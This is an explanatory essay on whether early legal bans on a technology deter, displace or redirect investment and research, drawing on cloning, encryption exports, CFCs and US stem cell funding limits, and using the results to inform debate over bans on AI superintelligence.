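# Do Early Bans on a Technology Redirect Investment and Research?

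## What counts as an early ban, and what counts as redirection

An early ban is a legal restriction that a government adopts before a technology has a sizeable industry or user base. Many countries outlawed human cloning when nobody had done it. Since 2015, the US Congress has kept the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would produce children with edited genes. Some legislators now propose similar restrictions on the most powerful forms of artificial intelligence. The effect of such a law depends a good deal on whether investors and scientists give up the field or continue the same work elsewhere.

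Advocates of early bans expect people to give up the field, and think waiting makes this less likely. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments will find AI harder to restrain once the economy depends on it and investors have put large sums into further progress. He also expects AI companies to lobby hard against limits as they grow. Scholars of technology call this difficulty the Collingridge dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer when it is new, but at that stage few people understand what it will do. Sandberg uses the dilemma in *Differential Technology Development* to explain why people with a stake in a technology rarely notice it while they could still change its course.

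Opponents of bans expect the work to go elsewhere. US House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that the US would lose its edge over China under a moratorium on AI development (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Castro (2025) argues more generally in *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* that nations that restrict inquiry fall behind.

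The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Barnett concedes that limits on AI research would weaken if researchers moved to states that refuse to cooperate, and he wants restraint to be international. Lord Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that Britain should first prohibit superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than people in every domain) at home and then build a coalition of states. Acting first makes sense only if Britain loses little in the meantime, or if the example it sets is worth the loss. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large these effects would be and how fast they would happen.

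Both camps also cite historical examples, often the less useful ones. If Anyone Builds It's *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, lists drugs, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing among the things that American regulators hold back. Most of these were already established industries when the government began regulating them. They show that a government can slow an industry down, which few people doubt, but they are weak evidence about whether it can keep one from forming.

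### Forms of restriction

Laws that people call bans differ a great deal in what they forbid. From the strongest to the weakest, the main forms are:

1. A criminal ban makes the activity itself an offence, whoever pays for it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill of this kind in September 2026, as Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the penalties at up to 20 years in prison for a person and a "corporate death penalty" for a company. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill, points out in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that it would also forbid anyone to fund such a system.
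2. A refusal to review applications works on products that need a regulator's approval. If the regulator may not read the application, no lawful trial can start. Laboratory research can stay legal. Congress chose this route for edited embryos.
3. A sale ban outlaws the trade and leaves use alone. Alabama's 1998 law on sexual devices made it a crime to distribute them for money, but residents could still use devices that they had bought in another state, as Grossman (2009), in *Courts Divide Over the Constitutionality of Sex Toy Bans*, explains.
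4. An export control requires a government licence to send a product or technical information abroad. For many years the US allowed general exports of encryption products only with keys of up to 40 bits (the longer the key, the harder the code is to break). Americans at home could use any strength they liked.
5. A funding bar withholds public money from an activity but leaves it legal. The Dickey-Wicker amendment of 1996, which Sandberg describes, did this to US research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos.
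6. A voluntary moratorium is an agreement among researchers or companies to stop for a time. (Legislatures also pass moratoria, and those belong higher up the list, according to what they forbid.) A panel of the US National Academies considered a voluntary measure against human cloning and thought that it would probably fail, according to the National Academies' *U.S. Policy-makers Should Ban Human Reproductive Cloning* (2002). Private fertility clinics already had many of the necessary techniques, and federal rules did not reach them.

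This ranking is by legal force, which is an unreliable guide to a rule's effect. A funding bar can leave a field that depends on public grants with little money, while an unenforced sale ban may change very little. Sandberg gives the example of a 2006 US law that left online gambling itself alone but stopped banks and card companies from processing the payments. People still got around it, but in his account no large market aimed at Americans developed. Rules can also affect products they don't directly cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* describes how the limit on encryption exports also affected what Americans could buy, because most American software companies did not want to build one product for export and a stronger one for home.

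### Outcomes, and the things that move

A restriction can lead to deterrence, where nobody does the restricted work anywhere and its money and people leave the field. It can lead to displacement, where the same work continues in another jurisdiction or with other funding. It can lead to substitution, where money and people move to a different, permitted technology that serves a similar purpose. It may also have no effect, because people ignore it or because nobody was going to do the work anyway. Displacement and substitution are the two forms of redirection.

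Deterrence and substitution can be hard to tell apart. A 1995 international protocol banned laser weapons designed to blind people. Sandberg notes that developers have since produced weapons that dazzle people or blind equipment, which is substitution. The website If Anyone Builds It suggests that a society worried about lost progress after a halt to AI should build more nuclear power plants and let biochemists run more experiments. If an AI engineer left the field to build reactors, that would be deterrence, because a reactor does not do what an advanced AI would do. The narrow medical AI that the website would exempt from the halt is closer to a substitute.

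Funding, researchers and the location of research can move independently. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on embryonic stem cells, which scientists take from an early embryo and which can develop into any tissue of the body. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* recounts that California responded in 2004 with $3 billion over ten years, so the money came from a new source and scientists already in the state could stay there. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* found no significant effect on the country's total output, but it did find a shift towards states and countries with more permissive rules. A study that counted only the US total would therefore miss the displacement.

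The natural records of funding are grants, public budgets and investment rounds, sorted by country and year. Companies publish little about the projects they drop, so researchers sometimes count products instead. In 1997 the firm Trusted Information Systems counted 963 American encryption products and 656 foreign ones, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The names on scientific papers are the best record of researchers' movements. They show who stopped publishing on a subject and who began publishing in another country or field. Surveys are less reliable. In *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*, a Dutch survey of animal researchers, most respondents said they would consider moving to another institute, state or country if the law no longer allowed their research where they were. But people who would consider moving may not move, and the answer doesn't distinguish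 changing employers from emigrating.

Addresses on papers and patents, and registers of clinical trials, show where research is done. Scientists can also move work abroad without relocating, by collaborating with researchers there. *Differential Impact of Science Policy* looked for this in stem cell research by scoring countries on how permissive their rules were and checking which countries' scientists Americans wrote papers with. The comparison group was American research on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes.

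Deterrence is the hardest outcome to establish. Domestic activity falls whether the work stops or moves abroad, so showing that the work stopped requires counting activity in every country where it could have gone, including those that keep poor records.

### What would have happened anyway

All of these measures need a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the restriction. Suppose a country bans a product, and ten years later nobody has invested in it. The ban may have scared investors off, or perhaps few customers wanted the product, or nobody could make it work. In all three cases, the records would show no companies and no investment.

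Human reproductive cloning, which means making a cloned embryo in order to bring a child to birth, fits all three stories. Many countries banned it, and Sandberg thinks the restriction succeeded simply because demand was very low. The technology also worked poorly. In 2002 the National Academies reported that only a small share of animal cloning attempts succeeded and that many clones died before or soon after birth, and judged that human attempts would probably fail. Even BIO, the American biotechnology trade body, supported a legally enforceable ban, and industries seldom ask for bans on products they hope to sell. But BIO also wanted to protect research cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo to study it or take stem cells from it, without starting a pregnancy.

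Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underrate restraint, because technologies that nobody built get little attention, and because observers assume afterwards that an abandoned technology never had a chance. One of his examples is the mechanised sawmill in England, which investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed it. If a rumour of a ban can deter investment, investors may also begin to leave while a bill is still under debate, so the date of a statute is a doubtful starting point for measuring a ban's effects.

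Displacement also has to be measured against what would have happened without the ban. American companies complained in the 1990s that export limits helped foreign firms that sold strong encryption. But demand for encryption was growing along with the internet, so those firms would have sold more even without the limits.

Economists often handle this with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in a restricted group with the change in a similar group that faced no restriction. Here are invented figures for the scientific papers that two countries publish each year in some field:

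| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that restricts the field | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| Similar country that does not | 60 | 90 | +30 |
| Difference between the two changes | | | −20 |

Output in the top row rose by 10 papers a year with the restriction, but the second row suggests it would have risen by 30, to 70, without it. The estimated effect is (50 − 40) − (90 − 60) = −20, a loss of 20 papers a year that the top row alone does not show.

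The estimated loss depends on the assumption that, without the restriction, both countries would have grown by the same amount. If we assume instead that they would have grown by the same percentage, the restricting country would have gone from 40 to 60, and the loss would be 10.

Displacement causes a worse problem, and the most important one for the dispute over early bans. Suppose that each country would have added 20 papers without the restriction, and that researchers who together write ten papers a year then moved from the first country to the second. The first country ends at 50 instead of 60, and the second at 90 instead of 80, as in the table. The method still gives a loss of 20, although the restricting country lost only 10 and worldwide output did not fall. Comparing two fields within one country avoids this, but has the same problem if scientists switch from the restricted field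 to the other one.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) applied the method to publication records to study the 2001 funding policy. The policy suits the method because, as Furman and colleagues noted in an earlier version, nobody had anticipated its particular form, so scientists could hardly have adjusted in advance. In the same version, they noted that the policy also released the first federal money the field had ever received. It was therefore a loosening compared with the month before, and it counts as a restriction only by comparison with the fuller funding the government might have offered.

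### The cases

The stem cell limits are the best-measured precedent. Evidence on the other four cases is rougher and comes from sources such as case histories, company records, market surveys and court files. One of the four is germline editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in a way that a resulting child could pass on.

| Case | Restricted activity | By whom and when | Form | State of the technology |
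|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Reproductive cloning; in some places research cloning too | Many countries and some US states, mostly after 1997 | Criminal ban | Poor success rates in animals; no human clone |
| Germline editing | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Council of Europe treaty, 1997; US Congress, from December 2015 | Treaty ban; refusal to review applications | No practical tool in 1997; first laboratory edits of human embryos in 2015 |
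| Encryption | Export of products with keys above 40 bits (56 bits from December 1996) | US government, until it relaxed the rules in January 2000 | Export licence | US standard since 1977; more than 1,600 products worldwide in 1997 |
| Sexual devices | Sale | Alabama, 1998; Texas under a similar law | Sale ban | Old product with established sellers |
| Embryonic stem cells | Federal funding of research that destroys embryos (1996) or uses new cell lines (2001) | US Congress, 1996; President Bush, August 2001 | Funding bar | First isolated in 1998; laboratory research |

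The cloning row leaves out much of the variation in cloning policy. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cloning* describes national laws in many other countries, a patchwork of state laws in the US, and an attempt at a binding United Nations convention that failed because governments could not agree on whether to include research cloning.

Only cloning and germline editing fully qualify as early cases. Stem cells come close, since the Bush policy came three years after the human cells were first isolated, according to *Voting on Embryonic Stem Cell Research*. Encryption already had a market inside and outside the United States when the dispute over exports peaked, although mass use of the internet was still new. Sexual devices were an old product by 1998, and Grossman writes that sellers and users challenged the Alabama law almost as soon as the legislature passed it, so an industry already existed.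 Encryption and sexual devices are good evidence of how an existing trade responds to a restriction, but they can't settle whether a ban would have kept the trade from starting.

The bills against superintelligence are similarly mixed. They target something that, by most accounts, nobody has built, but the companies that would build it are already large. Reason argues that the Sanders and Casar bill would cover models now in use, because it forbids any system with the capacity to automate AI research and its sponsors have said that today's models can do this. Cloning is the closer precedent for a capability that does not exist yet, and encryption is the closer one for an industry with customers and lobbyists.

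## What economic theory predicts

Economists usually start with the choice facing a single investor. Suppose a company is considering a product that would cost $30 million to develop and has a 10% chance of earning $500 million. (These figures are invented.) On average the product would earn $50 million, so the expected gain is $20 million and the company goes ahead.

The government then bans anyone from making or selling the product at home, though research stays legal. The company estimates a 30% chance that the ban will be repealed before its launch date. If it moved abroad, it would pay an extra $5 million and could still reach 80% of its market. It could also develop a permitted substitute, which would cost $30 million and have a 20% chance of earning $200 million.

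| Choice | Expected earnings | Cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban: develop at home | 10% × $500m = $50m | $30m | $20m |
| Ban: carry on at home and hope | 30% × $50m = $15m | $30m | −$15m |
| Ban: move abroad | 80% × $50m = $40m | $35m | $5m |
| Ban: switch to the substitute | 20% × $200m = $40m | $30m | $10m |
| Ban: give up | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With these numbers, switching to the substitute is the company's best option, but only by $5 million over moving abroad. If the substitute's chance of success were 17% instead of 20%, the company would move. It would also move if it could reach more than 90% of its market from abroad. The ban would deter the company from investing at all only if both alternatives lost money, which happens when it can reach less than 70% of its market from abroad and the substitute has less than a 15% chance of success. If enough countries copied the ban,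 moving would no longer be profitable, but the company would still switch to the substitute.

The example assumes the company can afford only one project. If it could afford two, it would already have been developing the substitute, which was worth $10 million even before the ban. The ban would then end one project and add nothing to the other. So a ban creates new work on substitutes only if money or skilled people are scarce, or if the ban makes the substitutes more profitable.

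### Induced innovation

Bans often make substitutes more profitable, because customers who can't buy the banned product look for something else. The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when something a business uses becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it or replace it. Economists call this induced innovation. Dugoua (2023) explains in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* that later economists extended the idea from prices to regulation.

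Companies' expectations matter as much as the rules in force. Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are chemicals that manufacturers once put in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, and some manufacturers began researching substitutes later that decade. Dugoua writes that they stopped around 1981 because they expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw little sign of regulation.

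An early ban should induce less innovation than a late one, because fewer customers depend on the product and would need a replacement. A legislature that acts early also has to define a technology before anyone knows what form it will take. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, cites bans on cloning and stem cell research as examples of clumsy definitions that advances in research easily got around. In such cases the substitute is almost the same as the banned product, so the ban changes little.

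### The value of waiting

The company could also keep its $30 million until it knows whether the government will repeal the ban. It would invest only after a repeal, with an expected gain of $20 million, and otherwise spend nothing. At a 30% chance of repeal, waiting is worth $6 million (ignoring the cost of delay), which is better than moving abroad but worse than the substitute.

Suppose instead that repeal is 70% likely. Continuing at home would be worth $5 million, but waiting would be worth $14 million, more than any other choice under the ban. The company would therefore do nothing for now, even though it thinks the law will probably change. In this example, waiting is worth more than the substitute whenever the chance of repeal is above 50%. A ban that investors expect to be temporary may therefore produce less substitution than one they expect to last, and until repeal, the delayed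 investment would look like investment the ban had deterred.

A government could avoid this by committing to a rule. *Providing Certainty* (2026) cites a series of studies in which greater certainty about taxes, trade or environmental policy encouraged investment. But it also notes that a government bound by its promise can't respond to what it learns later, a drawback that economists have studied much less.

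Society as a whole may also gain by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If the harm appears, some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming. If μ is the probability they give to a disaster, it changes over time according to

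dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. Suppose that people start at 50% and that λ is 10% a year. After ten quiet years, μ would be about 27%.

In this model, a sector should adopt the technology once the extra output is worth more than the expected loss. The expected loss is μ times λ, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the combined value of the lost output and the damage. Adoption should therefore begin slowly and speed up later. Private companies would adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that if a government can't set a separate tax for each sector, temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm may help.

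That conclusion depends on how people learn. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mostly for simplicity, that people learn equally fast however many sectors use the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) instead models people as learning partly by waiting and partly by developing the technology. Restraint keeps open the option of halting later, but if most of the learning comes from development, a ban also delays the knowledge that would justify lifting it. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because people learned a great deal from further development and it did no significant harm. The point about learning is fair, but a good outcome doesn't prove that the risk was worth taking.

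### The cost of moving people

The $5 million moving cost in the example is mostly a guess about how much it would cost to relocate or replace staff. Scientists and engineers have tacit knowledge, know-how they pick up through practice and can't fully write down. A company therefore can't move a project abroad just by sending the files. It also has to persuade its staff to go or train new people. If this raised the cost of moving above $10 million, moving would lose money.

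The search for CFC substitutes shows how much practical work can remain after the basic science is public. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but according to Dugoua, they still had to find out how toxic the molecules were, how to make them cheaply in bulk and how to adapt existing equipment. Some of this work required partnerships with customers, such as the electronics companies that cleaned components with CFCs. Experience helped a lot but didn't keep newcomers out. Of the 566 firms that patented inventions involving the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, while the experienced 13% filed 57% of the patents.

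Tacit knowledge also makes it hard for specialists to change fields. A specialist who emigrates can keep using her skills, but one who switches to another technology may have to start again. Investors don't have this problem, so a ban could push specialists abroad while their former backers stay at home and fund something else.

It is less clear whether a field is easier to move to another country when it is new. If only a few dozen people can do the work, another country can recruit them cheaply, but a small group is also easier to control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that scientists often depend on public grants and belong to close networks, where the norms of public agencies influence even privately funded work. In the early 1970s, biologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, then resumed them under stricter laboratory safety rules.

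### Sunk capital and the Collingridge dilemma

Suppose instead that the ban comes after the company has spent its $30 million, but before it knows whether the product works. Carrying on at home now costs nothing more and has an expected value of $15 million. Switching to the substitute is still worth $10 million, and moving is still worth $5 million if the company has to rebuild everything abroad, so the company stays and fights the ban.

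The company also has more to gain from repeal once it has invested. Before it had spent anything, certain repeal would have been worth only $10 million, the difference in value between the original project and the substitute. Now certain repeal would raise the project's expected value from $15 million to $50 million, so the company could justify spending up to $35 million to secure it. If the product succeeds, the company will have $500 million to defend. This is the main economic argument for banning a technology early.

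The American CFC industry behaved roughly as the example predicts. In 1977 Congress passed a ban on CFCs in spray cans, which pump sprays could cheaply replace. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to freeze the other uses, many of which had no cheap replacement. Dugoua reports that the industry blocked the proposal.

Such resistance is one half of the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described in 1980. The other half is that people know too little about a technology's effects early on. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". An early ban avoids the lobbying that a later one would face, but it may forbid something harmless or miss something that later turns out to be dangerous.

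Collingridge thought societies could mitigate the dilemma by keeping several technical options open, making technologies easier to control and managing how deeply they become entrenched. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that people often cite the dilemma but seldom mention these remedies. An early ban follows only some of his advice, since it prevents entrenchment but also removes an option.

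The historical record suggests that both halves of the dilemma are overstated. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that new technologies often cause familiar kinds of harm, such as air pollution from burning fuel, which regulators can foresee. Late control is often possible too. Governments forced manufacturers to clean up cars even after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The hardest cases were those in which scientists discovered a new kind of harm from something already in wide use, as they did with CFCs.

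### Two empirical tests

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) tested whether firms innovate less when growth would expose them to costly rules. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. The study covered 182,347 firms between 1994 and 2007. The share of firms that had patented something generally rose with firm size, but dropped sharply just below 50 employees.

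That drop could have had other causes, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at manufacturers whose export markets grew for reasons outside their control. On average, a 10% larger market raised a firm's patenting by about 1.1%. Firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, which makes sense if they were reluctant to grow past the threshold.

To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues measured how steeply patenting rose with firm size on each side of the threshold. The slope above it was 0.949 times the slope below. In their model this ratio equals (1 − τ)², where τ is the tax on profits that would discourage firms as much as the rules do. That makes τ about 2.6%, and a tax of that size would reduce innovation by 5.7%. The estimate is much less certain than the drop below 50 employees, which is visible in the raw data. Other plausible assumptions about how research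 spending turns into inventions give losses between 2.9% and 9.2%.

The rules discouraged minor inventions but had no clear effect on the most cited patents, perhaps because a large enough profit justifies the extra cost. They also shifted invention towards labour-saving technology, as the theory of induced innovation predicts when labour becomes more expensive.

Dugoua tested induced innovation more directly. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve the production and use of CFCs by 1998. She counted the American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 promising CFC substitutes. She compared these with patents and articles about 28 air-polluting industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone, chosen because their counts had followed a similar trend before the treaty.

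Relative to that group, each substitute gained about 21 patents a year between 1988 and 1992, an increase of almost 400% from the pre-treaty average of 5.4. The increase for articles was above 500%. But this method counts a patent several times if it mentions several substitutes, and about 40% of the patents did. Dugoua therefore also treated the 14 substitutes as a single unit and compared it with a weighted mix of other chemicals that had matched it before the treaty. This comparison gave increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

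Monthly patenting on the substitutes rose gradually after the treaty. Dugoua argues that if companies had invented the substitutes earlier and kept them secret, they would have rushed to patent them within months. Patenting also rose for substitutes that consumers never encountered, which makes consumer pressure a less likely explanation. Few firms seem to have switched from the comparison chemicals to the substitutes, since three quarters of those that patented on the substitutes had never patented on the comparison chemicals. The patent counts don't show which other research, if any, lost money and people to the new work.

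Neither study concerns an early ban. The French rules are labour laws that apply to firms regardless of what they invent, and a firm that accepts the cost can grow and innovate freely. The Montreal Protocol restricted a technology, but businesses had used CFCs since 1928 and people still needed refrigerators and air conditioning, so companies could count on a large market for a replacement. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which made moving production there less attractive. A country that bans a new technology on its own should expect less substitution than Dugoua found, and more displacement.

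### Testable predictions

The theory makes several predictions that evidence from actual restrictions could contradict:

1. After a ban, work should grow on permitted technologies that serve the same customers. Where there are no such customers yet, or nothing else can serve them, more of the money should leave the field.
2. Displacement should be greater when a company can reach most of its market from abroad, and should shrink as more countries adopt the ban. Export controls are a special case, because a company that moves abroad gains access to the customers it couldn't supply from home.
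3. Specialists should be more likely than investors to follow the banned work to another country.
4. Investment should begin to change when people expect a ban, which may be well before it becomes law.
5. If investors think that repeal is likely, they should hold back and then invest quickly once it comes. If the government makes the ban permanent instead, they should turn to substitutes.
6. Industries that have already spent heavily should lobby and sue more than industries that have not, so early bans should last longer than late ones.

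## A natural experiment: US limits on stem cell funding, 2001–2009

From August 2001 to March 2009, the US government would not fund research on embryonic stem cells obtained after the policy began. Scientists could still do this research with other funding. Because the rule came suddenly and applied to one field in one country, it created something close to an experiment. Researchers could compare the restricted field with similar American research and with the same research abroad.

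### Two funding rules

Congress had already adopted a broader rule, the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which it has attached every year since fiscal 1996 to the law that funds the Department of Health and Human Services (Levine 2006, *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research*). The amendment bars the department from funding research that destroys embryos, as extracting stem cells normally does. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin, who first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, therefore relied on money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

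Once extracted, the cells can multiply in a laboratory for years. Scientists call such a population a cell line, and they call starting a new one derivation. In 1999 the department's chief lawyer concluded that the cells were not embryos, so the government could fund research on a line if somebody else had paid for its derivation. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines on that basis in August 2000 and invited applications. It scheduled a meeting for 25 April 2001 to review the applications, but cancelled it a few days before while the new Bush administration reconsidered the policy.

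On 9 August 2001 President Bush announced that the government would fund research only on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed, where "the life or death decision has already been made". He said more than 60 lines would qualify. Five years later, according to Levine, the NIH had approved only 21. All 21 had been grown on mouse cells, which made medical use harder, and older lines were starting to show abnormalities. Congress voted in 2006 to fund research on newer lines, and Bush vetoed the bill. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009, but the Dickey-Wicker amendment stayed in force.

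Both rules barred only federal funding, so a university could use private or state money to study newer lines as long as it kept that work physically and organisationally separate from anything with a federal grant. The sums were modest. Furman and colleagues report that the federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cells in 2005, out of roughly $550 million on stem cells of all kinds, and they think private funders spent about as much. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, about twice what the federal government spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005. Donors would have found it much harder to replace federal money in a more expensive field.

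### Effects on American research

Furman and colleagues began with 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, taken from a list the NIH drew up in June 2001. They counted how many later papers cited these each year and noted the country of each citing paper's corresponding author. They did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference. Both fields had taken off in 1998 with discoveries by American scientists, and laboratories could not easily switch between them.

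Using RNA interference research as a benchmark, Furman and colleagues estimated that US stem cell research output was 51% lower than expected in 2001, 59% lower in 2002–03 and 29% lower in 2004–07. The shortfall over the whole period was 35–40%, but by 2007 they could no longer detect a difference.

The recovery was uneven. At the 25 leading research universities, output fell in 2002 and 2003 and then recovered almost completely, while other American institutions made up only part of the loss. Papers with only American authors fell the most. Papers coauthored by Americans and foreigners fell in 2001 but showed no effect after that. State governments later spent heavily on the field, but their first grants came in December 2005, too late to have started a recovery that began in 2004. Universities with rich donors and scientists with foreign colleagues evidently found ways around the funding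 limits.

The drop in 2001 needs a different explanation, because Bush announced his policy in August and a paper usually appears six months to a year after the project starts. The government had also never made a grant for this work, so nobody had lost one. Furman and colleagues suggest that the 2000 election made scientists doubt that federal money would come. That would fit the prediction that people respond to an expected restriction before it takes effect, but the drop might also mean that RNA interference was a poor comparison for embryonic stem cell research. American corresponding authors wrote nearly three quarters of the early RNA interference papers but only five of the 16 on embryonic stem cells, and Israelis wrote four. Furman and colleagues reply that Americans wrote a similar share of the follow-up papers in both fields before 2001, but that period lasted only about three years,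 and both fields were small.

They also compared embryonic stem cell research with research on adult and animal stem cells. They considered this a worse comparison, since many laboratories could switch from one to the other. Switching would have made the American loss look larger, but the loss looked smaller and was statistically significant only in 2002 and 2003. So there is little sign that many American scientists moved into other stem cell research. The policy may even have slowed that research a little, because many laboratories worked with several kinds of cell.

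### Why another study found no loss

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, by Keyvan Vakili and colleagues, found that the funding limits had no significant effect on total American output. They searched a large database and found 1,847 papers about human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. The US accounted for 34% of them, the same as its share of papers on RNA interference and more than its 29% share of papers on other stem cells over the same years.

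Much of the disagreement is about timing. Only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years after Thomson's discovery, so the years in which Furman and colleagues found the largest losses hardly affect the total. The count also runs to 2010, by which time American research had recovered and the limit had ended more than a year earlier.

The two teams also counted different papers. A paper can cite Thomson's discovery without using any human embryonic cells, and a paper that uses the cells may not cite any of the 16 early papers. Moon and Cho (2014), in *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields*, report an earlier suggestion that this explains why studies disagree. American research seems to decline in counts of papers that cite Thomson, and to hold steady in counts of papers that derive or use the cells. How papers are assigned to countries matters less. Vakili and colleagues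 credited every country with an author on the paper, but Furman and colleagues' result changed little when they counted any paper with an American address.

The 34% figures also lack a baseline. They show that the policy did no harm only if the US would otherwise have had the same share of both fields. Moon and Cho give earlier figures, which make the result more puzzling. The US share of embryonic stem cell papers rose from 22% in 1998–2001 to 30% in 2002–05, while the US share of RNA interference papers fell from 47% to 39%. A difference-in-differences calculation on those shares gives the restricted field a relative gain of about 16 percentage points.

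The policy is unlikely to have helped American scientists this much. More likely, there were too few papers before 2001 to make a good baseline, which is a weakness of every study of this episode. Most plausibly, the policy delayed American research by two or three years, and the totals had mostly recovered by the end of the decade.

The policy had a clearer effect on derivation, the work it was meant to avoid supporting. Moon and Cho sorted 993 papers by subject and found that the American share of derivation research fell from 25% in 1998–2001 to 14% in 2002–05. Over the same years, the American share of papers on turning the cells into other types of cell rose from 25% to 32%. China, South Korea and Britain all gained ground in derivation. The derivation percentages come from very few papers. They are consistent with counts of about two out of eight in the first period and five out of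 36 in the second, with a paper by authors from two countries counted twice. Even so, the American share fell in the area where the policy should have had the most effect. American scientists continued to study the cells but left more of the work of producing them to other countries, often in partnership with scientists there.

### Countries with stricter rules

Vakili and colleagues' most important result may come from comparing countries. They classed ten countries, including Germany, France, Italy and Japan, as constrained because laws or cultural norms held back embryonic stem cell research. They classed 34 others as flexible.

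| Share of papers, 1999–2010 | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference (from 1998) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Flexible countries | 54% | 43% | 37% |
| Constrained countries | 11% | 28% | 25% |

The constrained countries had plenty of capable biologists, as the other two columns show. Yet their share of embryonic stem cell papers was about 60% lower than their share of other stem cell papers. The US had no similar gap. Limiting the research itself seems to have held it back much more than limiting one source of funding did.

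Classifying the countries involved some judgement. Vakili and colleagues counted Japan as constrained, while Moon and Cho treated it as permissive. The result doesn't depend on Japan, though. Without it, the constrained countries would have 7% of embryonic stem cell papers and 19% of other stem cell papers, about the same proportional gap as when Japan is included.

A harder problem is that countries choose their own laws. If a country's voters are uneasy about embryo research, they may elect politicians who restrict it, but fewer scientists there may want to do it anyway, and fewer donors may want to fund it. The table can't separate the effect of the law from the effect of the unease. It also compares countries at one time, so it doesn't show what happened when a country changed its rules.

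The shares also don't show where the missing research went. If German scientists gave up embryonic stem cells and nobody replaced them, the British and American shares would still rise, because the shares must add up to 100%. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in worldwide output relative to RNA interference, but the field is so small that this result is consistent with anything from all the missing research moving elsewhere to a sizeable loss.

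### An opening for competitors

Some scientists abroad saw the American limits as an opportunity. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews that Dominique McMahon conducted in China, India and Brazil for a doctoral thesis on regenerative medicine, the use of cells and tissues to repair the body. Several people in each country told her that entering the field was strategic because the US and some other countries were reluctant to pursue embryonic stem cells.

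Publication records only partly support this account. Israel and Singapore each produced 4% of embryonic stem cell papers but only 1% of other stem cell papers. South Korea, Sweden and Britain also did relatively well in embryonic stem cell research. China, however, produced 6% of embryonic stem cell papers and 11% of other stem cell papers, so it specialised in the unrestricted research. Brazil was not among the 16 leading countries.

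Israel, Australia, Singapore and Britain were already strong in the field before 2001, so they might have done well without the American limits. According to Furman and colleagues, Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their support in the hope of gaining an advantage, but few countries changed their rules radically in response to Bush's policy, and foreign funding remained small by American standards. The limits probably encouraged countries that were already interested, but there is less evidence that they brought new competitors into the field.

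International collaboration is easier to document. Almost 30% of American papers about embryonic stem cells had foreign co-authors. Vakili and colleagues found that between 2002 and 2010, Americans in this field worked with partners in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in constrained ones, compared with only 1.5 times as often in the two comparison fields. Japan was one of the two most common partners for Americans in the comparison fields, but ranked ninth for embryonic stem cells. So part of the work did shift abroad, although most of the Americans involved stayed in the US.

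### California's replacement money

In November 2004, California voters passed Proposition 71 by 59% to 41%, authorising the state to borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. Supporters wanted to make up for the federal limits and hoped to attract scientists and companies. Connecticut, New Jersey, Illinois, Maryland and others followed with smaller programmes, and by 2007 the states were providing about $250 million a year, roughly ten times what the federal government had spent on human embryonic stem cells in 2005.

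Opponents challenged Proposition 71 in court and delayed the sale of bonds, so California's new institute didn't make its first grants, totaling $12.1 million, until April 2006. It could announce another $151.5 million that August only because the state treasury had lent it $150 million.

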